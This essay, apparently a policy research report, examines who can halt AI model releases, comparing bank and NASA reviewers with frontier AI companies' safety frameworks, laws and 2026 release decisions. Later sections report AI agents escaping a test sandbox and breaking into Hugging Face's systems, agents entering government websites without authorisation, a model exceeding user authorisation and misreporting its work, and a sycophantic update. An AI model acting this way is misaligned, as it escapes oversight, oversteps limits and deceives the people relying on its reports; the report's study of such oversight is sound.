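It also helps to compare organisations that faced the same danger, such as the banks Archegos defaulted on. Nomura lost about $2.9 billion, Morgan Stanley about $1 billion and UBS about $774 million, while Goldman Sachs, Deutsche Bank and Wells Fargo reported immaterial losses. Archegos had told Credit Suisse that other banks charged it more margin and adjusted the amount as its bets changed. Those terms probably protected the other banks, but they did not prevent Nomura's large loss, so the size of each bank's position and how quickly it sold must have mattered too. To learn about reviewers from this comparison, researchers would need to know how the risk staff worked at the banks with small losses.

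The Columbia Accident Investigation Board made one comparison that included successful launches. It reported a failure rate of 2.9% for rockets checked by the Aerospace Corporation, compared with 14.6% for commercial ones. The corporation, a research organisation funded by the US government, independently checks rockets for the Air Force before launch and is not subject to cost or schedule pressure. The Air Force may also have bought better rockets or spent more on each launch, so the corporation's reviews may explain only part of the gap. Its staff start work when the Air Force sets the design requirements and continue through the countdown, so they are involved early, as supporters of the enabler role want, without depending on the launch team.

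## Who may stop a release under AI companies' written rules

Most leading AI companies publish a frontier safety framework, which lists the model capabilities that require extra safeguards before release. They usually leave the final decision to senior executives. This is weaker than NASA's written policy before the Columbia accident, which let any employee stop an operation, although in practice NASA's safety staff had little power to do so.

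*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a research group that tests AI models, compares 12 companies' policies, including those of Meta, Microsoft and xAI. It lists conditions for halting a deployment among the policies' common elements. However, a reviewer who thinks such a condition has been met may still have no right to halt the deployment.

### OpenAI's advisers and its chief executive

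OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, limited the development and release of models based on their risk. It also created an internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, according to the entry *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)* in AGORA, a database of AI policies. The second version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), details the group's role in releases.

Staff first test the model and send the group a report on its capabilities. The group then judges whether the model has reached a "High" or "Critical" threshold in one of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, or AI that improves AI. A High model significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. A Critical model could create an unprecedented kind of threat.

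If the model is rated High, staff also report on its safeguards. The group can recommend release, ask for more tests, or find the safeguards insufficient and recommend stronger ones or a more limited release. These are all recommendations. The chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision and may accept any remaining risk.

The group can't hold up a release by withholding its recommendation either, because leadership can decide without it. OpenAI states that the group cannot "filibuster". At Bank E in Mikes's study, by contrast, a deal could not go ahead until the risk department signed.

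The chief executive or a delegate also appoints the group's members and its chair. Members serve one-year terms, which leadership may renew, and the chair has the final say within the group. The factories in Gujarat had similar power over the auditors they chose. The comparison is imperfect because the group's members are not selling a service to OpenAI and may care a great deal about safety, but a member who objects often could easily lose their seat within a year.

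OpenAI also wants the group's recommendations to be "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk of severe harm. This is close to the enabler role. It makes sense when a small change would fix the problem, but it could make a member reluctant to recommend blocking a release altogether.

The group has more power over detection. It approves the descriptions of how each severe harm could happen, decides whether a doubtful case falls under the framework, and can ask for deeper tests or outside opinions. The framework also covers AI agents that only OpenAI's own staff will use, if they are a substantial advance, so a product team can't avoid review by keeping such an agent internal.

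OpenAI promises to record the group's decisions and reasoning, and employees may ask for a summary of its recommendation, with exceptions for highly sensitive information. For major releases, OpenAI also promises to publish its reasons for going ahead, but it need not publish what the group recommended. Employees could therefore know about an override that the public never hears of. Griffin's override at NASA was easier to judge because the two reviewers' objections were public.

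### The board committee above the chief executive

OpenAI's board has a Safety and Security Committee that may ask leadership for reports, review a release decision and reverse it. OpenAI announced in September 2024 that the committee could delay a release until safety concerns were resolved.

The committee gained a firmer basis in October 2025, when OpenAI reorganised its business as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose. The attorneys general of Delaware and California agreed not to oppose the change, on several conditions:

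- The committee belongs to the board of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, which controls the company.
- It can require further safeguards or halt a release, even when the company's risk thresholds would allow the release.
- Its chair sits on the foundation's board but not the company's, and can observe the company's board meetings.
- On safety and security questions, the company's directors must consider only its mission and not shareholders' profits.

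Unlike the Safety Advisory Group, the committee can therefore refuse a release without being overruled by the chief executive, and it can act on a danger that the thresholds leave out. Two state officials also have an interest in whether OpenAI keeps its commitments.

The committee's weak point is detecting the releases it should stop. The 2025 framework does not require it to approve each release, so a launch goes ahead unless the committee steps in. The directors depend largely on what leadership tells them and have far less time to study a model than the staff who tested it. They resemble the uninformed principal in Aghion and Tirole's model, except that they may not even see the proposal. Most of the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board at the time of the reorganisation. Like the bank boards in Aebi and colleagues' study, they may not want to hear about risk.

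A strong committee could make up for much of this by asking to see every Safety Advisory Group recommendation, and any disagreement within the group, before a release. OpenAI's rules let the committee demand such reports.

### A rule against release and a person who can refuse

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to show how it meets new legal requirements. OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation for managing the most serious risks. The new document bars OpenAI from deploying a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels unless it adds safeguards that reduce the risk sufficiently.

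Its sixth section, on who is responsible, names companies and a board of directors, but no individual reviewer. OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible for complying with California's law, and OpenAI Ireland Limited for complying with the European Union's code of practice. The Irish company's board oversees the risks for EU purposes. The section refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for details of who decides on a deployment, and that framework gives the decision to the chief executive.

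A rule that bars release when risk is too high is different from a person's right to refuse a release. Suppose the head of testing believes a model's remaining risk is too high and the chief executive believes it is acceptable. The chief executive can release the model without breaking the rule, because the rule depends on the chief executive's own judgement of the risk. If the head of testing had a right to refuse, the model would have to wait until the two agreed or someone with authority over both settled the dispute.

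A rule can still restrain a chief executive when anyone can check whether the company has broken it, as with a limit on a test score. OpenAI sets score levels in advance that suggest a model may have crossed a threshold, but the final finding rests on a "holistic judgment" of all the evidence. This is reasonable because a single score can mislead in either direction, but it leaves more room for argument when a launch is valuable. Numerical limits also protect less if the people they restrain can change them, as when Credit Suisse raised its limits for Archegos.

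Rules also cover only the dangers they list. The blogger Zvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objects that the framework applies only to specific harms that OpenAI can name and measure. In 2025 OpenAI moved persuasion out of the framework and into its other policies. The 2026 document covers "harmful manipulation", but OpenAI calls its approach exploratory and has set no risk levels for it. A reviewer who thought a model was dangerously good at manipulating voters would have no threshold to cite, and would need one unless they had a general right to refuse a release.

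### The missing standard for Critical models

The 2025 framework looks strictest on Critical models, which OpenAI must stop developing until it has "specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard". *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical review by AI Lab Watch, pointed out that OpenAI had not yet worked out what those safeguards would be. OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level.

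In August 2026 OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cybersecurity capabilities in Astra, a model it was preparing for release. On 18 August it announced that it would change its Preparedness Framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that a rewrite was under way and that most of the document dated to 2023. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) rated the model Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient for release under the framework.

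*OpenAI has already ended an internal pause*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, calls the condition for ending a halt "completely circular" because OpenAI stops until it has specified a standard that it chooses itself. The post acknowledges that the board committee reviews the matter, but argues that outsiders would learn nothing even if OpenAI followed the process perfectly, because it had never published the standard. It recommends that companies publish their criteria before they decide how dangerous a model is.

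OpenAI published a good deal about the safeguards, including tests of how often Astra refused harmful requests and whether it tried to get around security restrictions. Outsiders can use this to judge the safeguards, but it doesn't answer the objection, because a company that sets the pass mark after seeing the results can always pass, even if it acts honestly. The same problem would weaken a reviewer inside OpenAI, who could call the safeguards too weak but could not point to a written requirement the safeguards had failed to meet.

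### Stops before release

OpenAI's newer rules give staff more power to stop work during training than to stop a release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a system that monitors powerful models while they use tools in training and testing. If the system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

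Under this rule, doubt is a reason to stop, as it would have been under the technical authority that the Columbia board proposed. But a pause in training is much easier to order than a delayed launch, because the company usually loses only hours of computing and no customer is waiting. The rule is therefore weak evidence of what would happen if the same teams wanted to stop a release the day before its announcement.

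OpenAI has also added a "blocking alignment evaluation process before internal use" for Astra and similar models, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). An alignment evaluation tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend. "Blocking" suggests that a model must pass before employees may use it, which would cover internal launches, but the overview does not identify anyone who judges the result or can waive the requirement.

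On 28 September 2026, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that structured safety documents should be required before any frontier training run of a certain kind continues. It was still working on a framework to make this a formal practice. Such a rule would put the burden on the people who want to proceed, as long as someone else decides whether the documents are good enough.

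There has also been a dispute over who does the assessing at OpenAI. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July and divided the work among existing teams. OpenAI denied disbanding the team and said that research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. Both sides agree that senior staff are responsible for separate subjects. This arrangement may work as well as a single team if safety is the main job of those staff and Jain can take a concern to the chief executive. But somebody would still need to notice a danger that falls between two subjects.

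### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave one reviewer a bigger part in the decision. Its Responsible Scaling Policy created the post of responsible scaling officer to oversee the policy. Under the version that took effect in May 2025, the officer and the chief executive together decide whether a model's safeguards are adequate. Before going ahead, they must share their decision and the evidence with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with no financial stake in Anthropic that helps choose its directors.

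Google DeepMind's 2025 Frontier Safety Framework requires staff to write a safety case, a reasoned argument that the risk is acceptable, when a model reaches a dangerous level of capability. Google makes the model generally available only after a corporate governance body finds the safety case adequate.

| | OpenAI, 2025 | Anthropic, May 2025 | Google DeepMind, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who assesses | Testing staff and the Safety Advisory Group | Testing staff | Testing staff |
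| Who recommends | The Safety Advisory Group | Staff, with comments from other experts | Staff, through the safety case |
| Who decides | The chief executive or a delegate | The chief executive and the responsible scaling officer | A corporate governance body |
| Who can override | The board's safety committee | No special procedure, beyond the board's general powers | No special procedure |
| Who is told | The board's safety committee; employees who ask | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust | Government authorities, for some serious unresolved risks |

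Anthropic's joint decision comes closest to a personal right to refuse. If the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer must both agree, either can stop a release. But the policy had no procedure for settling a disagreement between them, and the chief executive has far more power in the company. The officer's independence matters too. Jared Kaplan, who took the role in 2024, is a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer. He is senior enough to make a refusal hold, but he also has a large stake in the company's success and a leading role in the research under review.

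The Long-Term Benefit Trust is more independent but has less say over any one model. It learns of the decision before the release and can object, but it has no stated right to block the release. Its power comes from choosing directors, which may influence the company over years but is too slow to settle a dispute over an imminent launch.

Under Google's rule, a release that needs a safety case can't go ahead until the governance body approves it, whereas a release at OpenAI can go ahead if the board committee does nothing. Google's default is useful, but how much it helps depends on who sits on the body. A body made up of executives who all want the product could approve a weak safety case, and Google's framework doesn't require members to be independent of the people responsible for the model.

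The 2025 frameworks from Meta, Microsoft and xAI do not give ordinary safety reviewers a veto. At Meta, reviewers from several fields examine the remaining risk, and a leadership team approves the release, asks for more information or requires further safeguards. Microsoft leaves the decision to executive officers or their delegates. xAI planned to make a "risk owner" responsible for reducing each main danger, but did not give that person an explicit right to block a release.

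### What happens when a rival goes first

Several companies have kept the right to relax their requirements if a competitor is less careful. OpenAI may lower its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones. OpenAI reasons that such a release could raise the risk to the world so much that its own safeguards would achieve less. It must first confirm rigorously that this has happened. It must also judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk, admit the change publicly, and stay more protective than the rival.

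Whether OpenAI's reasoning holds depends on what people do when one model refuses to help them. Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 people ask OpenAI's model for help with an attack. OpenAI blocks 99 of them, and everyone it blocks then tries a rival. If the rival helps all of them, all 100 people get help, so OpenAI's safeguards achieve nothing. If the rival helps only half, about 50 people get help in total. If OpenAI then relaxed its safeguards and blocked only 60 people, it would still be more protective than the rival, but about 70 people would get help. The condition about overall risk should forbid that change, but it is the hardest condition to check.

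A clause of this kind could also start the race that Bouvard and Lee describe. OpenAI says it included the last condition to avoid a "race to the bottom", and the public admission may discourage casual use of the clause. But "more protective" could mean only slightly more protective. If every company promised only to stay slightly safer than the least careful one, each could lower its safeguards when that company did.

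In its ordinary reviews, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group also considers the risk that other companies' models already create when it judges whether safeguards are sufficient. A competitor's careless release could therefore make the group more willing to recommend a launch, even if OpenAI never uses the special clause, which would require a public admission.

Under other companies' rules, too, safeguards could depend on what rivals did. Anthropic's May 2025 policy allowed it to lower its safeguards if a rival passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection. In that case it would acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy to separate what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. It argued that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace.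 Google DeepMind warned in its framework that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. Meta judged its models partly by whether they would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe, so a danger that a rival's model already posed might not count.

The companies reasonably argue that a developer that stops alone loses money and influence, and that the public may be no safer if a worse model takes its place. But these clauses also give a product team an answer to almost any refusal. Archegos used the same kind of argument to win easier terms from Credit Suisse. A reviewer who can be overruled because of what a competitor does needs a good way to check what the product team says about that competitor, because the team has a strong incentive to exaggerate.

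### What the law adds

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) became law in September 2025. It requires large developers of frontier models to publish a framework describing how they assess catastrophic risks, review the results before deciding to deploy, and use internal governance to make sure staff follow the process. OpenAI's framework for this purpose, the Frontier Governance Framework, covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident, a much lower threshold than the thousands of deaths in its Preparedness Framework.

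The act also lets California's attorney general seek up to $1 million for a violation, including a company's failure to follow its own published framework. OpenAI could therefore be penalized for breaking its promise not to deploy a model above acceptable risk. A reviewer who is about to be overruled can warn that the release might break the law, which was the most effective argument reported in Ahlawat and colleagues' interviews. However, OpenAI still decides what risk is acceptable, and $1 million is small compared with the value of a major release.

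SB 53 also prohibits retaliation against employees who work on critical safety risks and report a serious danger, and it requires large developers to provide an anonymous way to report such dangers internally. This may make employees more willing to speak up, but the law does not require the company to wait for an answer to a report before it launches.

New York's RAISE Act was originally stronger. The bill that legislators passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing on changes that brought it closer to California's law. Even the original bill included no reviewer to enforce the ban. The developer would have first judged whether a risk was unreasonable, and the state could have challenged that judgement later.

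The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI covers in the most detail how a company organises its reviewers. The code is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories agree to proceed with a model only if they find its risks acceptable. They also agree to put a member of senior management in charge of supporting and monitoring the company's risk work, and that person must not also run research or product development. Staff who assess risks should be independent enough to judge them without bias.

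These terms address the conflict of interest that arises when a research chief reviews the company's own models. The executive in charge of risk work would have senior rank and no product to launch, much like the stronger risk officers in Ellul and Yerramilli's study. But the code does not give that executive the right to block a release. Outside the company, the European Commission has that power because it can restrict or recall a model under the AI Act, although a recall may come too late if the harm can't be reversed.

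None of the three legal instruments requires a company to let anyone below the chief executive block a release. A company could let its chief executive overrule every safety reviewer and still comply with all three, as long as it carried out the required assessments, kept to its published framework and could defend its judgement that the risk was acceptable.

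## AI releases that safety staff questioned, delayed or stopped

These rules leave a lot to the judgement of AI companies' leaders, and public accounts of particular releases give some idea of how leaders have used that judgement. Most of these accounts come from anonymous employees, people who resigned, or the companies themselves, so they are weaker evidence than the internal records that investigators obtained at NASA and Credit Suisse.

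### Google's Bard

In March 2023, two employees who reviewed Google's AI products tried to stop the launch of its chatbot Bard, Grant and Weise (2023) reported in the New York Times article *In A.I. Race, Microsoft and Google Choose Speed Over Caution*. The reviewers believed that Bard made inaccurate and dangerous statements, and their risk assessment recommended against releasing it. According to Grant and Weise, Jen Gennai, who ran Google's Responsible Innovation group, then edited the assessment, removing the recommendation and playing down the risks. Google opened Bard to the public on 21 March, less than four months after OpenAI released ChatGPT.

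Gennai told the newspaper she had corrected inaccurate assumptions and listed additional risks. She said that because Bard was an experiment, the reviewers were not supposed to advise on whether to proceed. Google said it had released Bard as a limited experiment because of these debates.

Alba and Love (2023) spoke to current and former employees for Bloomberg's *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say*. They reported that Google had told ethics staff not to obstruct or try to kill its generative AI tools. Gennai told Bloomberg that she had passed the analysis to senior leaders from product, research and business, who chose to go ahead with a limited launch.

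The reviewers found a danger and recommended against launching, but their recommendation may never have reached the people who decided. According to the New York Times, Gennai removed it. By Gennai's account, the leaders saw a longer list of risks but still no recommendation against launching, because she did not think the reviewers should make one. In Discovery's case, by contrast, Griffin had to accept the risk knowing that there were two no-go votes.

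Of these AI cases, Gennai's explanation comes closest to spelling out an enabler role, in which reviewers could say how risky Bard was but not whether Google should launch it. The evidence is fairly good for a press account, since two newspapers reported the conflict separately and Gennai responded on the record. Accounts differ on whether her edits made the assessment milder, and settling that would require comparing the two versions of the document.

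### GPT-4o and a week of testing

OpenAI announced GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, five months after it published its first Preparedness Framework. Employees told the Washington Post that the safety team felt pressure to rush the new tests for catastrophic risks to meet a launch date OpenAI's leaders had already chosen (Verma, Tiku and Zakrzewski, 2024, *OpenAI promised to make its AI safe. Employees say it 'failed' its first test*). The company had sent invitations to a launch party before anyone knew whether the model was safe to release. One person said, "We basically failed at the process."

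A member of the Preparedness team told the newspaper that staff had squeezed the tests into a week. That person thought a week was enough, but said OpenAI was rethinking how it did this work. A company spokesperson said OpenAI had not cut corners, but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

In this account, the short deadline made problems harder to detect, but nobody refused to approve the model. A team with a week can run the tests it has already designed, but has little time to follow up a strange result or repeat a test that went wrong. The Wall Street Journal later reported that a post-launch analysis had found GPT-4o more persuasive than OpenAI's internal standards allowed. OpenAI's published assessment, from August 2024, rated the model's persuasion risk as medium, which was low enough for release.

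Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team, resigned in the week of the launch. The team studied how people could control AI systems much more capable than themselves. On 17 May, Leike wrote on X that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get enough computing power. Sam Altman, the chief executive, agreed that OpenAI had a lot more to do.

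Leike's criticism is good evidence that safety research had trouble competing for resources, because he criticized a powerful former employer under his own name and Altman partly conceded the point. It is much weaker evidence about GPT-4o. His team did long-term research, and his statement did not describe an attempt to delay that model or any other.

### An update that testers disliked

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT excessively flattering. The chatbot praised poor ideas, encouraged people's anger and supported impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later and explained what happened in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

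Before the release, the model did well in most automated evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. But some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI's release tests did not include one for flattery, so the testers had no measurements to support their impression. OpenAI launched the model because of the positive signals from users, and later said this was "the wrong call".

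The New York Times article *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that people given the new version in OpenAI's trials were more likely to come back to ChatGPT every day. Flattery can itself bring users back, so the evidence for launching was partly a result of the chatbot's flattery.

OpenAI's explanation is unusually useful because the company had little to gain from admitting that it went ahead despite its testers' doubts. But OpenAI did not say who made the decision, or report that any tester asked to stop the launch. The testers' feeling that something was slightly off was a much weaker objection than a vote against launching.

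OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour, including deception, unreliability and personality, as reasons to block a launch, even when it could not measure the problem precisely and the results from users looked good. This lowered the standard of proof for an objection, a standard that ethics staff at other companies had found very hard to meet. OpenAI's leaders would still decide whether a problem was serious enough to block a launch, so the testers did not have a veto.

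### Safety teams under a research executive

In July 2026 OpenAI put its safety and research teams under one leader. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff in a memo that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, the new vice-president of research and safety, according to a Wired report cited in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026). Johannes Heidecke, who had run safety systems since 2024, was leaving, and Saachi Jain became interim head. It was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had placed its safety organisation under a research leader.

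This is embedding as defined earlier, since the reviewers and many of the people whose work they check now had the same manager. It may well improve detection, because safety staff who work with the people training a model can notice bad behaviour months before release and change the training to correct it. But Glaese also became responsible for both the progress of research and the objections to it. When the two conflict, one executive can resolve the conflict before it reaches anyone else, and outsiders would not see that an objection had been overridden.

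OpenAI also denies the Financial Times report that it disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. The newspaper has not withdrawn the report. Constantin, who repeated it, later acknowledged that not asking OpenAI for comment first was a mistake. Nobody appears to have lost a job, so the dispute is partly about whether people with the same manager and divided duties are still a team.

Several senior people left OpenAI at around this time. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) lists Heidecke; Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics; Joshua Achiam, who had led the mission alignment team; and Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams. Axios does not give their reasons, so it is unclear whether they had lost an argument. Their departures meant that OpenAI entered a difficult few months with fewer people who had the rank and experience to insist on a refusal.

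### The training pause and the delay to Astra

In July, OpenAI's AI agents escaped their restricted environment during a test and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. In response, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results, for two weeks on the newest models it meant to release. OpenAI disclosed the pause on 18 August and said its stricter security had caused "great cost and delays" to its research. It estimated that the new monitoring used about a fifth as much computing power as the work it monitored.

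OpenAI paused only some of its work. Fortune (2026) reported that other research and work on products for customers continued. OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer and restarted it on 28 August.

The possible Critical rating for Astra had given OpenAI a separate reason to slow down. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, announced the possible rating and said the company was pausing internal work on Astra that did not meet its new security requirements. In Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, a White House official said OpenAI had voluntarily told the administration that it planned to delay the release.

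The written rules seem to have had some effect here. A Critical rating required stronger safeguards, and OpenAI announced the possible rating before it had finished its tests, which made the rating awkward to ignore. But OpenAI never suggested that it might abandon Astra. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reported from the start that the company would eventually release it, so any dispute would have been about how long to wait.

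OpenAI began releasing the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after its first announcement. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reported that only businesses would have access at first, so they could fix weaknesses in their systems.

It is hard to tell how much safer the delay made Astra. OpenAI reported that in a test that tried to trick the models into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. In another test, Sol tried to attack the surrounding security systems 56% of the time and Astra never did. These are large improvements over an older model, but to measure the effect of the delay, OpenAI would have to compare the released Astra with the 7 August version.

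Published statements do not name a reviewer who demanded the pause or the delay. Altman defended the decision, writing that OpenAI had always said it would act if capabilities outpaced safety. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without a pause. Freedman is an outsider, but his argument is plausible. Researchers who are hard to replace can have real power over a launch without formal authority, because executives know they might leave. That power depends on the job market, and star researchers would have more of it than ordinary reviewers.

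### The cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI confirmed the report the same day. According to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied* (Gangwar, 2026), OpenAI had expected the new version to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at handling tasks without human help.

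Jain, by then described as head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Kanchwala reports in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* that it had done worse than its predecessor in evaluations of whether it stayed within what the user had authorised and whether it accurately reported what it had done. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, adds that the model would go beyond the original request without asking for further directions.

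The two faults are worse together. If an agent deletes the wrong files and reports it, the user can try to restore them, but if it reports that the task went smoothly, the user may not find out until much later.

News outlets described the decision differently. Gangwar wrote that OpenAI had cancelled the launch, while the Associated Press called it a delay in a story Japan Today published as *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*. Both descriptions are partly true. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) reported that OpenAI gave up this version but said it would keep using the same base model for later versions of GPT-6.

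A successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November, so customers waited roughly a month longer than planned for a better Astra. A month's delay and a repaired model would be a very good result for a safety team. But the November release matters as much as the September cancellation, because the refusal held only if GPT-6.2 met the standard that GPT-6.1 had missed. If OpenAI lowered the standard to release GPT-6.2, the refusal only delayed the launch by a month.

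The decision also seems to put OpenAI's April 2025 promise into practice, since deception and unreliability were both on its list of behaviour problems that could block a launch. This time the safety staff had test results as well as an impression, so their case was easier to defend than that of the testers who had felt the flattering update was slightly off.

### Who decided, and whether anyone objected

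None of these accounts identifies who decided to cancel. The Associated Press attributed the safety concerns to OpenAI's researchers, and Jain explained the outcome, but that doesn't show that Jain or the researchers could have stopped the launch alone. Under OpenAI's written rules, the chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision.

The accounts also don't mention anyone at OpenAI who wanted to go ahead. Jackson refers to a "seemingly unilateral decision", but objects that OpenAI acted without a government, and the article does not discuss a dispute inside the company. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford welcomed the cancellation in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, but said that "we need a way to determine how these decisions were made".

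The public facts fit several explanations. Jain's team might have refused to support the launch and held out against executives who wanted it. Altman might have seen the results and agreed at once not to launch. Or the researchers who built the model might have withdrawn it because they were disappointed with it and expected something better within weeks. Only the first explanation has a reviewer's refusal stopping a launch that would otherwise have happened.

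The executives probably did not need much persuading. Altman had been calling for the industry to slow down, and OpenAI had publicly cited its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, on the need for "extreme caution". The week before, the company had again paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that agents had exceeded their instructions and entered government websites without authorisation. On the day of the cancellation, it published its guidelines on safety cases for training. After all this, releasing a model that had become more deceptive would have embarrassed the executives.

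The cancellation also came a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump in Washington, when the industry was under pressure to show that it could control its products. Some people suspected a publicity stunt, since calling a model too dangerous to sell also advertises how powerful it is. Jackson doubts that this fully explains the decision, partly because investors had been reacting badly to talk of safety problems.

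The cancellation hurt OpenAI. It came just before DevDay, the company's annual conference for software developers, and some users promised to switch to Anthropic. Both companies were also preparing to sell shares to the public. Even a cautious chief executive could have found reasons to launch, so the decision deserves some credit, whoever made it.

### What one stopped launch can prove

The cancellation disproves the strongest version of the worry about embedded safety teams, which is that no major launch can be stopped once they report to a research executive. OpenAI put its safety teams under one in July, and in September it cancelled an important release for the reasons its head of safety described. The safety staff evidently detected the problem, and nobody overrode the conclusion that the model was not ready.

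OpenAI's cancellation of a model in 2026, after it had merged safety with research, cannot show that the reorganisation was harmless. We do not know what a separate safety organisation would have done with the same results. It might have stopped the model earlier, or stopped GPT-6 Astra as well. Comparing OpenAI with its own past does not help much either, because the merger was not the only change. In 2024 a dedicated Preparedness team hurried its tests to meet a launch date, and by that comparison the merger made the safety staff stronger. But by 2026 OpenAI had also had a serious security incident, its models had become far more capable, and its leaders had begun to ask for a slower pace.

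How much a cancellation shows about a safety team's power depends on what the company's leaders wanted. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 30% chance that a company's safety team has an effective veto, then hears that the company has cancelled a model with poor test results. This figure and the others here are invented.

| | Leaders already favoured caution | Leaders wanted to launch |
|---|---:|---:|
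| Chance of cancellation if the team has a veto | 90% | 80% |
| Chance of cancellation if it does not | 75% | 10% |
| Observer's estimate that the team has a veto, after the cancellation | 34% | 77% |

If a company's leaders were already cautious, they would probably have cancelled the model whether or not the safety team had any power, so the cancellation is almost no evidence of the team's power. The evidence from OpenAI in September 2026 seems closer to this case. A cancellation that the chief executive was known to have opposed would be much stronger evidence, even if the model were less important.

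A delay also costs less when a company already has a product on sale, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra. Suppose, again with invented figures, that Astra earned $1 billion a month and its successor would have earned $1.1 billion. Delaying the successor by a month would then cost $100 million. If OpenAI had had nothing else to sell, the same delay would have cost the full $1.1 billion. Both figures would be higher if customers left for a rival. A safety team's power to hold back an improvement therefore may not extend to a product the company depends on.

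Customers would also have disliked the faults in GPT-6.1. Andrea Baronchelli, a professor at City St George's, University of London, compared releasing it to selling a car whose brakes sometimes fail. A business that pays for an AI agent wants it to follow instructions and report honestly, so a product manager thinking only of sales might have wanted to wait. Ethics staff at other companies found it easiest to win arguments about faults like these. A model that customers love but that endangers other people would be a harder case, and we can infer little from the cancellation about how OpenAI would handle it.

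The flattering update of 2025 was closer to that harder case because users liked the flattery, and OpenAI launched it. The delay to Astra in August was also closer, because many customers would have paid for a model that was very good at finding security flaws, and the danger was mostly to other people. OpenAI held Astra back for less than four weeks, then restricted access to its most advanced cyber abilities.

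OpenAI dropped a planned adult chatbot after unease among its staff, and one senior employee reportedly resigned over the idea. But investors were also worried, according to *OpenAI abandons plans for adult chatbot amid internal and investor concerns*, which relies on the Financial Times. The cancellation therefore doesn't show that staff would have stopped the product on their own.

A single case is also weak evidence of how often safety teams succeed. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Sol and Luna in the same month that it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. All three may have been fit for release, or the safety staff may have had doubts that they did not press. On the day of the cancellation, Britain's AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models, but OpenAI kept selling it.

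The safety team's recommendation, any reply arguing for release, and the name of the person who decided, all recorded before the decision, would settle much of the question of whether safety staff can block a launch. OpenAI has promised to publish its reasons for major releases, but this covers models that go ahead, so outsiders may get less information about a cancelled model.

### How widely to release Claude Mythos

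Anthropic's main decisions about dangerous capabilities in 2026 were about who could use a model. In April it announced Claude Mythos Preview, which was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting security flaws. It gave the model only to selected organisations that would use it to repair important software.

Anthropic's *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* (2026), which describes the model's testing, states that the Responsible Scaling Policy did not require this restriction, so Anthropic's leaders chose a narrower release than their own rules demanded. This reflects well on their judgement at the time, but a reviewer who wanted the same restriction for the next model could not cite a rule requiring it.

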